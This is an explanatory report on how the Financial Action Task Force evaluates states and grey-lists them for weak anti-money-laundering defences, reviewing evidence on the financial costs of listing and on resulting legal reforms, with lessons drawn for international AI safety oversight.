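# Peer review and grey-listing of states: the anti-money-laundering record and what it offers AI safety oversight

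## How states are reviewed and put on the grey list

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems come from companies in a handful of countries, and people almost everywhere use them. Few governments can test such a system for dangerous abilities or work out what went wrong after one causes harm. Some AI governance researchers think finance offers a model for closing these gaps. Criminals move money to wherever the checks are weakest, so poor supervision in one country is a problem for the others too. Since 1989 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, has set standards against money laundering, which means passing off the proceeds of crime as legitimate income. It has states inspect one another's defences and publishes the names of those with serious gaps. A state on its "grey list" must work through an agreed plan of reforms before it can come off.

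This is a useful model for AI only if the reviews and lists improved supervision in the states that started with the least, rather than just leading them to pass more laws. Whatever caused the improvement in banking must also have some counterpart in AI. Neither condition is obviously met, and both depend on the details of the procedure.

### Members and standards

The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, created the FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989, according to *What are FATF Blacklists and Grey Lists?*, a guide by Sanction Scanner, which sells compliance software. The FATF focused first on drug money and issued its original 40 Recommendations in 1990. It took on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. Neither the FATF nor its Recommendations rest on a treaty, and the Recommendations bind banks only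 once a government writes them into its own law. This helps to explain why inspection and publicity became so important.

The FATF has 40 members: 38 states and territories, plus the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The 38 include Russia, although the other members have suspended its membership. Most of the world belongs to one of nine regional bodies, which evaluate their own members against the same standards. For example, GIABA covers West Africa, ESAAMLG covers eastern and southern Africa, and MONEYVAL covers European states outside the FATF. The FATF's network also includes 20 observer organisations, such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The network covers more than 200 jurisdictions. The FATF prefers this word to "states" because some of them, such as the British Virgin Islands, are not states.

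Power within this network is uneven. The FATF's plenary, the meeting of its 40 members, decides all additions to and removals from the grey list by consensus. Haiti and Nepal, both on the list, have no seat of their own there. Under a recent guest scheme, a few members of regional bodies now attend, representing themselves. Kenya has taken part while on the grey list, and Nigeria first attended in October 2025, at the plenary that removed it from the list. In June 2026, a new Global Strategy Group brought the chairs of the regional bodies together with the FATF's president for the first time (FATF, 2026). The group can advise but has no vote on the lists.

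### What the reviewers grade

A mutual evaluation is a review of one state's system by experts from other states and international bodies. It produces two sets of grades.

The first set covers technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws, powers and institutions exist. Reviewers go through the 40 Recommendations one at a time. Recommendation 3, for example, requires a state to make money laundering a crime, and Recommendation 10 requires it to make banks verify their customers' identities. Recommendation 29 requires it to have a financial intelligence unit, the office that receives banks' reports of suspicious payments and turns them into leads for the police.

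The second set covers effectiveness, meaning whether those laws and institutions produce the intended results. Reviewers assess this using 11 "immediate outcomes". The first is whether the state understands its own risks and coordinates its policy, and the second is whether it cooperates with other countries. The third and fourth cover supervision of banks and other financial firms, and of the lawyers, accountants, estate agents and jewel dealers through whom money also passes. The fifth is about stopping criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts, and the sixth is about the use of financial intelligence. The remaining five cover investigating and prosecuting money laundering, recovering criminal assets, prosecuting terrorist financing, keeping money from terrorists, and sanctioning those who finance weapons of mass destruction.

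Both scales have four steps, and the FATF's assessment methodology defines them as follows.

| Step | Technical compliance, for each of 40 Recommendations | Effectiveness, for each of 11 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Compliant: no shortcomings | High: the state achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs only minor improvements |
| Second | Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | Substantial: the state achieves it to a large extent and needs moderate improvements |
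| Third | Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: the state achieves it to some extent and needs major improvements |
| Bottom | Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: the state achieves it barely or not at all and needs fundamental improvements |

The FATF added effectiveness grades in 2013, for its fourth round of evaluations. Before that, reviewers had looked mainly at whether the right laws were in place. The FATF assesses powerful countries in the same way. In the 2026 evaluation of the United States, for which reviewers visited in March, the FATF (2026) assessed both the country's compliance with the Recommendations and the effectiveness of its measures.

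Poor grades lead to closer review by the FATF. In the fourth round, a state qualified for this review if it received one of the two lowest grades on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations, or on any three of six core ones. It also qualified if it scored "low" on six of the 11 outcomes, or "low" or "moderate" on nine of them with at least two lows. So a state with a complete set of laws could still end up on the grey list if those laws had little effect.

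### From evaluation to listing to removal

Côte d'Ivoire, which GIABA evaluated, has recently been through the whole procedure. The state first sends the reviewers its laws and regulations, with an account of how well it thinks the system works, backed by statistics and sample cases. A team of legal, financial and police experts then visits, typically for about two weeks, and questions ministries, supervisors, prosecutors and private banks. The team writes a draft, the state disputes what it thinks is wrong, and outside reviewers check the draft for consistency with other reports. The plenary of the body in charge then debates and adopts the report. Publication follows a further quality check across the network, which can take months. The FATF, for example, adopted its reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 and planned to publish them in September or October.

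A state that receives a bad report gets a one-year observation period before it can be put on the grey list, and the least developed countries can have longer. The FATF says the rest of the network supports the state in fixing the problems during this period. In practice, more than a year passes before listing. Based on the dates in the FATF's grey-list statement of 19 June (FATF 2026), Papua New Guinea had 17 months between the adoption of its evaluation report and its listing, Bosnia and Herzegovina 18, Iraq 19 and Kuwait 20. All four used the time for reforms. The FATF listed Kuwait even though it had made progress on the "vast majority" of its recommended actions.

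If progress falls short, the case goes to one of four regional Joint Groups, committees drawn from the FATF and the regional bodies. The group drafts an action plan in consultation with the state. The government commits to the plan at a high political level and the state goes on the grey list, as happened with Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024. Kuwait's plan has three items and Vietnam's has ten.

From then on the state reports to its Joint Group, which meets three times a year. A state with no immediate deadline may skip a round of reporting, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June 2026. Côte d'Ivoire kept reporting, and at that month's plenary the FATF made an "initial determination" that it had substantially completed its plan. The FATF credited the country with six reforms, including better checks on who really owns companies, more police use of financial intelligence, and a sustained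 rise in investigations and prosecutions for money laundering and terrorist financing.

The last step was a visit by the Joint Group. On such visits, the group verifies that the implementation of reforms "has begun and is being sustained" and that the political will to continue remains. It does not grade the country again on the 11 outcomes used in the original evaluation. The visit went well, and on 30 October 2026 the plenary took Côte d'Ivoire off the list after two years.

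Algeria needed 20 months to get off the grey list, Namibia and Monaco 28 months each, Bulgaria three years, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four. A state that leaves the list keeps working with its regional body, and its officials often take part in evaluations of other countries. The next full evaluation is supposed to detect any backsliding.

Some states stay on the grey list after the deadlines in their plans expire. By June 2026 this had happened to Cameroon, Haiti, South Sudan and Vietnam, and Haiti and South Sudan had been on the list for five years. The FATF's main response was firmer language. It "encourages" Haiti, acknowledging the social, economic and security crisis its government faces, and "strongly urges" Vietnam, whose deadlines expired in May 2025. In October the FATF put Vietnam on notice for its slow reforms, Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters in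 *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*. The next step is the black list, which the FATF sometimes uses. It moved Myanmar from the grey list to the black list in October 2022, after Myanmar's deadlines had passed.

Syria and Yemen are stuck on the grey list for a different reason. Both made their commitments in February 2010, and in June 2014 the FATF found that both had substantially addressed their plans "at a technical level". It noted that Yemen had established a fully operational financial intelligence unit. But inspectors could not visit either country because of the security situation, and they have not been able to since. Both countries are still on the list more than 12 years later, and a bank can learn very little from this about the current state of their laws or offices. A procedure that ends with an inspection can't be completed if inspectors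 can't get in, and some of the states with the least capacity are also among the most dangerous to visit.

### What the two lists ask of other states

The grey list is formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", and the FATF does the monitoring itself. It encourages other countries to take its published findings into account when they judge risk, but does not call on them to apply extra checks to customers from a grey-listed state. It also warns against cutting off whole classes of customers or disrupting humanitarian aid and the money that migrants send home.

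The black list is formally called "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action". Unlike with the grey list, the FATF calls for enhanced due diligence on every country on it, according to *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*. This means banks ask more questions about who a customer is and where the money comes from, and watch the account more closely. In the most serious cases, the FATF also calls for countermeasures, such as restricting financial dealings with the country or refusing to let its banks open branches. Iran and North Korea face countermeasures, while Myanmar faces only enhanced due diligence.

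What a bank must do depends on the law where it operates, and governments can go further than the FATF asks. Until 30 June 2026, the United Kingdom did so by requiring enhanced checks on customers from "high-risk third countries", which included countries on both the grey and black lists. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that, under the amended regulations, an FATF listing makes these checks compulsory only if the country is on the black list. British firms must still apply them wherever they judge the risk of money laundering to be high, and they can consider a country's reputation in that judgment. American practice is looser in form. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, tells institutions to consider the FATF's position when they review their own policies.

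Formally, the grey list is a notice to readers, and it has just lost its automatic legal force in one of the world's main financial centres. Any remaining pressure on listed states has to come from embarrassment and from markets. Banks, investors and buyers avoid a listed state although no rule forces them to, and economists have tried to measure what this costs the country.

### The current round and the current lists

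In October 2025 the FATF adopted the first two reports of a new round of evaluations, on Belgium and Malaysia. The new round runs on a six-year cycle, while the previous one took about ten years. The FATF (2025) describes the new evaluations as more time-bound and more focused on risk, with greater emphasis on what countries achieve. Countries with gaps now receive a "roadmap" of key recommended actions to complete within three years. The shorter cycle should keep the published grades more current, but the few specialists in a small finance ministry will have to prepare for a full inspection nearly twice as often.

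No state has yet gone onto the grey list because of a report from this round. The four that were added in 2026 were listed based on reports from 2024, under the old rules. The evidence on how listing affects a country therefore comes from the earlier system, in which a state could wait a decade between evaluations.

The list has been shrinking. In October 2025 the plenary removed Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa. In February 2026, as New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) records, it added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea and removed nobody. In June it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq while Algeria and Namibia left, so that FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions. On 30 October it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. FinCEN's notice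 of the changes, carried in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), mentions no additions, which leaves 18:

- in Africa, Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan;
- in the Middle East, Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen;
- in Asia and the Pacific, Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam;
- in Latin America and the Caribbean, Bolivia, Haiti, Venezuela and the British Virgin Islands;
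- in Europe, Bosnia and Herzegovina.

The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Most jurisdictions on the grey list are not rich, although Kuwait and the British Virgin Islands are exceptions. Eight of the ten jurisdictions that left the grey list between October 2025 and October 2026 were African.

Most listed states eventually get off the list. According to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, by October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly named 112, of which 85 had since made the necessary reforms and left the process. These figures are weaker evidence that public listing is effective than the page claims. They show that three quarters of the named jurisdictions satisfied the FATF, which had itself approved their plans and decided when each plan was complete. They include no comparison with similar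 states that were not listed, many of which were presumably also passing laws and hiring investigators in those years. They also don't show what happened in the 85 jurisdictions after the inspectors left.

### Laws, capacity, results and harm

Much confusion about the FATF's record comes from treating four different achievements as one. A country with no defences against money laundering can achieve one of them, technical compliance, by passing laws that make laundering a crime and create a financial intelligence unit. A competent drafting team can deliver this in a few months, even if the new unit has only two employees and no computers.

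Next the government hires and trains analysts, buys software and gives the unit access to tax records and the company register. These steps build regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, legal powers and access to information that let a state apply its rules. This capacity costs money every year, and the state can lose it when trained analysts leave for jobs at banks. Then the analysts' leads reach prosecutors who know how to use them, and courts start to convict launderers and confiscate their assets, which is what the FATF means by effectiveness. The last step, which may not happen, is that criminals find it harder to enjoy their profits and commit fewer crimes, so harm falls.

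Any of these steps can happen without the next. A law can go unused, and a well-staffed unit can send excellent reports to police who ignore them. Prosecutors can try many minor couriers while the large sums go out through a different bank or country.

The FATF grades the first achievement and the third. It has no separate grade for capacity, but considers it within other grades, as when reviewers ask whether an agency has adequate resources, and includes it in individual action plans. It does not grade harm. The FATF's explanation for removing Namibia from the grey list in June 2026 is typical. Namibia had approved an amended counter-terrorism strategy, which is a document. It had built capacity by giving its financial intelligence unit adequate staff and money, and its investigators and prosecutors resources and training. It had also shown results, because its agencies had demonstrated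 that they could investigate and prosecute laundering effectively. The FATF did not estimate how much dirty money passed through Namibia before or after, and would have struggled to do so because launderers do not report what they launder.

Prosecutions are the closest thing the system has to a measure of success. Of the 18 jurisdictions on the grey list, 11 have plans that explicitly call for more investigations or prosecutions of money laundering. Prosecutions are easy to count and hard to increase through paperwork alone, but a rise is ambiguous. It may mean that the police have become better at catching launderers, that there are more launderers to catch, or that prosecutors have learned to add a laundering charge to cases they would have brought anyway. Several plans guard against the last possibility by calling for cases "in line with" the country's risks, so that a state whose main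 problem is corruption cannot satisfy the FATF with many laundering cases based on petty theft.

These distinctions matter for AI because a country can quickly copy another's AI statute, but most countries lack people who can test a model or reconstruct a failure. The FATF's grades measure this kind of expertise least directly.

The procedure can improve a state's anti-money-laundering system in three ways. The first is the review itself, which publicly identifies the system's weaknesses. The second is technical assistance, which includes training, advice, tools and money from other states and international bodies, both in the observation year and after listing. The third is pressure from the listing and from any response by banks and investors. The effects of the three are hard to separate afterwards because a grey-listed state usually gets all of them. By the time Côte d'Ivoire left the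 list, it had been through an evaluation, an observation year with the promise of support, and two years of public listing. Its improvement could be due to any of these, or to a government that wanted the reforms anyway.

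## What grey-listing costs a country

Researchers disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country financially, and some have found no cost at all. Most explanations of the list's power nevertheless depend on that cost. The list's supporters argue that banks and investors pull back from a listed country, and that the country's own banks then press the government to do what the FATF wants. If they are right, the FATF can enforce its rules without any legal power over the states that break them, and other fields might be able to copy the method.

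Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, called the mechanism "market enforcement". After the FATF publishes a country's name, foreign banks treat business with that country as riskier. They ask for more documents, hold payments for a manual check, or end the relationship because the checks cost more than the business earns. Less money enters the country. Local banks and firms that depend on foreign credit lobby for reform, and eventually the government acts. Morse expects this only where the listing body is a credible judge and countries compete for the same capital.

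Few studies trace the whole chain from listing to reform. Most compare the dates of listings with flows of money and, when flows fall, infer that banks reacted. There is hardly any statistical evidence for the lobbying step, although industry groups and officials in Thailand and the Philippines did push for reform because they feared the lists.

### Evidence that money stays away

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) comes closest to observing banks' behaviour directly. It uses monthly counts from 2004 to 2014 of payments sent through SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks. After a country joined the grey list, the number of payments it received from the rest of the world fell by 7 to 10%, while the number it sent did not change.

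The fall in payments received fits Morse's argument, but other findings are a little puzzling. A country whose banks lose their foreign partners should struggle to send money as well as receive it. The decline was also more likely in payments from countries with weak laundering controls of their own, where one would not expect to find the strictest banks. Collin and colleagues found only limited evidence that trade or other flows suffered. The count of payments also doesn't measure their value, since a migrant's $100 transfer home counts as much as a $10 million loan.

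Morse estimated that listing cut a country's bank inflows by 15 to 16% between 2010 and 2015, using quarterly figures for cross-border bank liabilities, a measure of international bank lending. The sample covered 39 countries, only 10 of them listed, according to Kida and Paetzold's summary in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021).

Kida and Paetzold's study, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, produced the largest and most quoted estimate. Foreign money comes and goes for many reasons, such as American interest rates, commodity prices or a change in the country's credit rating, and some of these factors are also correlated with being listed. To isolate the effect of listing, they started with 2,842 variables that might matter and chose among them with a technique called double-selection lasso. It selects the variables that best predict inflows and those that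 best predict a listing, then estimates the effect of listing with an ordinary regression that includes both sets.

The sample covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of them listed at some point between 2000 and 2017. Total capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP around a listing (95% confidence interval roughly 4.6 to 10.5%). Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6%. The total fall is very large. Only about a quarter of emerging and developing countries had a bigger quarterly decline during the global financial crisis.

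Listing may not have caused all of this. The 7.6% is an average over seven quarters, from three before the announcement to three after. In Kida and Paetzold's charts, inflows drop sharply in the quarter of the listing and then rebound. Averaging over more quarters should dilute a drop like that, but their estimate grows as the window widens, from 4.8% over three quarters to 8.2% over nine. They acknowledge that the estimates for wider windows may reflect other influences. Listings also make up only about 0.7% of the observations.

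*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, includes more listed countries and finds a much smaller effect. It covers 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, and estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. The higher figures come from averages over the quarters around a listing, again with control variables chosen by lasso. The lower ones come from comparing the same country just before and just after the FATF publishes its decision, which leaves out anything banks had already done in anticipation.

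A country that comes off the list recovers only 40 to 70% of the inflows it lost. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute this to relationships between banks, which end quickly but are slow and costly to rebuild. They have some direct evidence, since the range of foreign counterparties sending payments to a country narrows after a listing and only partly widens again around the country's removal. The losses are concentrated in emerging and developing economies, where capital inflows fell by about 2.5% of quarterly GDP. In advanced economies the fall was about 1.2% and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

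These results depend heavily on the choice of control variables. The simplest version of the model controls only for each country's usual level of inflows and for anything that affects all countries in the same quarter. In that version, listing has no statistically significant effect on bank inflows. The effect becomes significant once Lagarda and Verastegui add further variables, notably American interest rates. This is odd because American interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the simplest version should already have accounted for them.

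Public lenders may hold back as well as banks. De Koker, Howell and Morris (2023), whose work Lagarda and Verastegui cite, examined 177 countries from 2000 to 2020. Development aid and World Bank lending tended to be lower while a country was on the list and to stay lower after it left. They call this a correlation, because a government in trouble may lose aid and land on the grey list for the same reasons. If listing does cause the drop, it leads public lenders to withhold money from the troubled governments they are meant to help.

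Market enforcement also depends on local banks suffering enough to lobby. *The FATF Greylisting Effect On Banking Sector Performance*, which covers 98 listed countries from 2000 to 2025, found that local banks earned less from fees after a listing, probably because they handled less cross-border business. But for the first two years they earned more on each loan by widening the gap between the interest they charged and the interest they paid. Overall profitability, foreign investment and the supply of credit did not change significantly, and most of the effects were temporary. If local banks can pass the cost on to their borrowers, they have less reason to lobby than Morse's argument assumes, unless they expect something worse to follow.

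### The argument that the penalty is a myth

The political scientists Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) think the financial penalty is mostly imaginary. Lagarda and Verastegui cite this work as evidence that estimates in this field depend on the sample and on how a listing is defined.

Case-Ruchala and Nance began by reproducing Morse's result. Morse's regression had used only 10 of the 47 countries listed in that period, because many countries had no data for control variables such as public debt or money supply. When Case-Ruchala and Nance dropped the controls but kept the same small sample, the estimate barely changed, which suggests the controls had little effect on it. Without the controls, they could add the other 37 listed countries and 88 that the FATF had never listed. The estimated fall in bank lending then shrank from about 14% to between 2 and 3%, and was no longer statistically significant.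 They also point out that the original estimate was larger than the fall in the recession of 2007 to 2009, when the median country's cross-border bank liabilities fell by only 10%.

Case-Ruchala and Nance then extended the record of listings to 2020 and switched to a newer statistical method. Older models can use countries already on the list as the benchmark for countries that have just joined it, which can distort the result. The newer method groups countries by the date they were first listed and compares each group with countries that were never listed. Case-Ruchala and Nance applied it to bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid, and found that listing had no significant effect on any of the four. The aid result conflicts with what de Koker and colleagues found. One of the older models did show a fall in World Bank aid, but the fall disappeared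 under the newer method.

"No significant effect" can mean that there is no effect or that the data are too noisy to show one. For bank lending, the newer method's best estimate is a fall of about 10%, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 35% to a rise of 26%, a range that includes Morse's figure. The regression on the larger sample is far more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 7%, but it relies on the older kind of model that Case-Ruchala and Nance criticise. They have shown that Morse's number was fragile, but not that the true number is zero.

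Their other evidence is about how banks make decisions. They interviewed a handful of compliance experts, many of them at companies that help banks vet customers, and came away expecting the FATF's lists to have little influence. Banks screen customers against dozens or hundreds of lists, which often conflict. One compliance officer, quoted in earlier research, had 35 pages of list titles, twelve to a page. The vetting companies also sell detailed data on individual customers, and a list of whole countries is crude by comparison. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of 13 global banks, publishes a 107-question questionnaire for assessing foreign banks that doesn't mention the FATF's lists.

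This evidence is useful but limited. Half a dozen interviews can't establish how the world's banks behave, and people who sell data on individual customers have an obvious reason to think country lists are crude. Banks in London also couldn't treat the grey list as one among hundreds while British law still required enhanced checks for countries on it.

Governments work hard to avoid grey-listing even though the penalty is hard to find. Case-Ruchala and Nance explain this with an idea from sociology, the "rational myth", which is a procedure that looks so technical and well designed that people assume it works without checking. Governments believe that a listing will cost them money, so they hire consultants and change their laws. One official told another researcher that the prospect of blacklisting was like "a gun to the head". When the laws change, the FATF and outside observers conclude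 that the lists work, which strengthens the belief even if no bank has moved any money. Case-Ruchala and Nance compare the FATF to OPEC, the oil producers' group, which other states treat as a powerful cartel despite evidence that it cannot set the world price of oil.

Much of the evidence for market enforcement fits this theory equally well. A minister who rushes a bill through parliament to avoid a listing behaves the same way whether the financial threat is real or imagined. Only data on flows of money can show which explanation is right, so the disagreements over samples and methods matter a great deal.

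### Why the results differ

Morse used the same source of bank data as Case-Ruchala and Nance, so their disagreement comes mainly from which countries they included. Listed countries also often have other problems, such as a corrupt government, a nearby war or a falling currency, any of which would drive investors away even if the FATF had not listed them. The reliability of an estimate therefore depends on how well it compares listed countries with unlisted ones that had similar problems.

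The timing of listings makes the effect of grey-listing harder to measure. Kida and Paetzold's table dates 23 listings to February 2010, when international capital flows were still recovering from the financial crisis. They try to allow for this with a variable for the crisis and adjustments for each year. Lagarda and Verastegui adjust for each quarter, which removes more of any worldwide shock and may partly explain why their estimate is smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate for emerging and developing economies alone is still only a third of Kida and Paetzold's, so the inclusion of rich countries does not explain the difference.

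The studies also differ in what they count as a listing. Both of these working papers include the FATF's first list, from 2000 and 2001, which named Russia, Israel and Hungary among others. That list was harsher than today's grey list. *Testing Money Laundering's Economic Costs* (Nershi, 2021) describes how FATF members responded to it with financial warnings or other sanctions. Nershi compared each listed country with a weighted mix of similar countries. The list lowered GDP per person in a third of the countries studied, while news of a major laundering scandal had no such effect. So a public FATF label can do economic damage that the underlying problem does not, at least when governments back the label with sanctions.

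The grey list has never had that backing, and its language has become milder. From 2010 to 2015, the FATF also published an intermediate "dark-grey" list of countries that had made too little progress or had refused to agree to a plan, and it asked its members to consider the risks they posed. Morse's data cover those same years. The FATF did not add its disclaimer about extra checks until 2019. Case-Ruchala and Nance use only listings from 2010 onwards, but they combine the grey list with the harsher ones. An average across these versions may overstate the effect on a country added in 2026.

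The frequency of the data also matters, because annual figures will hide most of a dip in inflows that lasts only one or two quarters. This may be why Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, in a study of 126 countries that Kida and Paetzold summarise, found no consistent effect in annual data. But Case-Ruchala and Nance found no significant effect in either annual or quarterly data, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

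Finally, banks may react before the listing, because attentive ones can guess from the published evaluation that it is coming. A comparison of the months before and after the listing would then miss part of the effect. When Lagarda and Verastegui measured from the first public announcement instead of the formal listing, the estimated drop in bank inflows rose from 1.25% to 1.55% of quarterly GDP. Anticipation therefore seems to have a real but fairly modest effect, far too small to explain the gap between their estimate and Kida and Paetzold's.

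### The estimates in dollars

Both working papers measure inflows as a share of *quarterly* GDP. The table applies their estimates to a country with a GDP of $20 billion a year, or about $5 billion a quarter.

| Estimate | Fall in inflows in one quarter | Total if every quarter of a year were as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold: 7.6% | $380 million | $1.52 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui: 1.3 to 2.6% | $65 million to $130 million | $260 million to $520 million |

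The right-hand column is probably too high in both cases. Kida and Paetzold's charts show inflows recovering soon after the drop, and Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates cover only a short period around the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui also give annual figures of 0.6 to 0.8% of GDP for banking and capital inflows. These figures spread the loss over the whole period of the study, including years when the countries were not listed, so they don't measure the cost of a year on the list.

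The larger estimate is easy to misread. Kida and Paetzold say in their data description that they use quarterly GDP, but they state the headline result simply as 7.6% of GDP. *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a note by the law firm White & Case, repeats it in that form. A finance minister who read the note would reasonably conclude that a listing costs $1.52 billion, four times the estimated loss in a single quarter. If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right that the grey list gets its power from fear, misreadings like this one add to that power.

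Even the correct figures measure lost inflows rather than lost income, since a country does not have to repay a loan it never received. The harm comes from lost investment and from the higher interest that local firms pay when foreign credit is scarce. The harm also depends on how much money leaves the country, and the two papers' findings on this contradict each other. In Kida and Paetzold's charts, outflows fall by about 3% of GDP at the time of listing, which offsets around half of the lost inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui find that capital outflows rise by about 1.8%, which makes the loss worse.

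Some of the missing money may be illegal, which the system is meant to keep out. Lagarda and Verastegui can't separate legal from illegal flows, but they argue that a fall this broad must affect lawful business too. Some of the money may also have moved to informal channels, where supervisors are even less likely to see it. Kida and Paetzold looked for signs of this in unrecorded flows and found a slight increase, too small to explain most of the drop.

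### A small penalty or an unfair one

The evidence suggests that grey-listing modestly reduces inflows, mostly in poorer economies, rather than causing a financial crisis or having no effect. Governments' fear of being listed is much better documented than this fall in inflows.

If governments fear grey-listing but it does little economic harm, the list gets them to act while taking little from their citizens. But this works only as long as governments believe in the penalty, and they can check for themselves whether it is real. A finance ministry that sees its neighbours spend years on the list without obvious damage may stop hurrying to comply. Fear of being listed also gives a government a reason to satisfy the FATF with as little effort as possible, by passing laws. A new body that listed states for weak oversight of AI would not have the FATF's reputation. It would have to persuade governments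 that companies and investors would care about a listing, and its first few listings would show whether they did.

If the cost is real and falls on poorer countries, grey-listing raises a problem of fairness as well as effectiveness. An advanced economy with serious gaps in its defences can expect to lose little or nothing, while a developing one with the same gaps loses foreign credit and perhaps aid. The developing country's inflows also do not fully recover after it has done everything the FATF asked.

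Poorer countries may not always pay more. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs 2025), a Federal Reserve paper, found that laundering risks raise the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies, where enforcement is strong, than in developing ones. But that result concerns the price of payments in general, not the effect of grey-listing. Price data may also miss customers who lose access altogether, because a payment that a bank refuses to handle has no price.

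A government that can't afford trained analysts will find it harder to hire them after its foreign credit shrinks. If the grey list works because listed countries lose inflows, a body that copied it would need to provide the poorest states on its list with at least enough money and trained staff to offset what they lose by being listed.

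## Whether listed countries changed their laws and enforcement

The grey list is meant to improve countries' defences against money laundering, and lost capital is only a means to that end. Because governments fear the list, it could speed up reform even if banks barely react to it. The best evidence that it has done so concerns laws that make it a crime to give money to terrorists. The evidence on supervision and prosecution is weaker, and there is very little on the list's effect on crime itself.

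### Laws against terrorist financing

The attacks of September 2001 cost between $300,000 and $500,000, and the money moved mainly through ordinary bank transfers that nobody flagged as suspicious. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center about her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse said that fewer than 10 countries had laws against financing terrorism at the time. Many governments passed new laws after the attacks, but the laws often had large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had strong laws. The FATF published the first grey list in February 2010. By about 2015, more than 100 countries had strong laws.

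Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* gives the list much of the credit. It concluded that listing worsened the consequences of not adopting laws against terrorist financing, and so significantly increased the number of states that had them. The timing supports this. Governments had a strong motive to act from 2001 onwards, and the UN Security Council and the G8 were both working on the problem, yet strong laws spread slowly until the FATF began to name countries.

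Countries also faced pressures other than listing in those years. The FATF and the regional bodies were carrying out a round of mutual evaluations, which covered both listed and unlisted countries. In 2015, after a series of terrorist attacks, the FATF checked whether 194 jurisdictions had made terrorist financing a crime. According to the FATF (2022), 27 of them expanded their laws during this exercise to deal with people who travel abroad to fight for terrorist groups. By the end, all but four had a separate offence of terrorist financing. The FATF had also threatened to suspend Turkey, one of the listed countries that changed its law, and Morse says the threat was part of the reason Turkey acted.

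A law against terrorist financing is among the easiest changes for listing to bring about. The FATF can specify what the law must contain, parliament can pass it in a single vote, and few people lobby against it. Even so, many countries did only the minimum. Only 71% of the jurisdictions in the 2015 exercise criminalised funding a terrorist organisation for a purpose unrelated to an attack.

### Laws and results in the FATF's own figures

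In April 2022 the FATF first published figures on how countries were doing across its whole standard. They covered the 120 jurisdictions evaluated in the fourth round by December 2021, of which 29 were FATF members and 91 belonged only to regional bodies. The table gives the share that received one of the top two grades.

| What the reviewers graded | FATF members | Members of regional bodies only |
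|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance, average over 40 Recommendations | 85% | 73% |
| Effectiveness, average over 11 outcomes | 43% | 14% |
| Understanding risks and coordinating policy | 83% | 19% |
| Cooperating with other countries | 86% | 42% |
| Supervising banks and other firms | 17% | 7% |
| Using financial intelligence | 58% | 18% |
| Investigating and prosecuting money laundering | 32% | 1% |
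| Confiscating criminal assets | 39% | 12% |

Across all 120 jurisdictions, the averages were 76% for technical compliance and 21% for effectiveness. The FATF describes the 76% as the share of countries that have satisfactorily implemented its Recommendations. It is more likely the share of individual grades that were good enough, because averaging the results for the 11 effectiveness outcomes gives almost exactly 21%. A country can therefore count towards the 76% and still have serious gaps in its laws.

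The equivalent figure for technical compliance in 2012 was 36%, so laws have clearly improved. The FATF did not yet grade effectiveness in 2012. Its later assessments found supervision effective in just 10% of the jurisdictions, and the investigation and prosecution of money laundering effective in 9%. Only 3% did well on whether banks, lawyers, estate agents and other private firms took the precautions the law required.

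These numbers make the situation look a little worse than it is. The FATF counts a "moderate" grade as a failure, and most countries got one for supervision. So a country outside the 10% may well have supervisors who visit banks and sometimes fine them.

The FATF does not break its results down by national income, and membership is only a rough substitute for income. Its members produce about 85% of the world's output, but they include middle-income countries such as India, while some members of regional bodies, such as Monaco, are very rich. FATF members and other jurisdictions differ by only 12 percentage points in technical compliance, but the gap is wider in prosecuting money laundering. Nearly a third of FATF members were effective at this, compared with one of the other 91 jurisdictions.

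In *No Country for Dirty Money*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 4 and compared them with each country's characteristics. A country with twice the GDP per person scored 0.16 to 0.27 points higher, or about half of the typical spread between countries. Countries with larger populations also scored better. They suggest this is because much of the cost is fixed. A small country needs a financial intelligence unit, a bank supervisor and specialist prosecutors just as a large one does, but has fewer taxpayers to pay for them.

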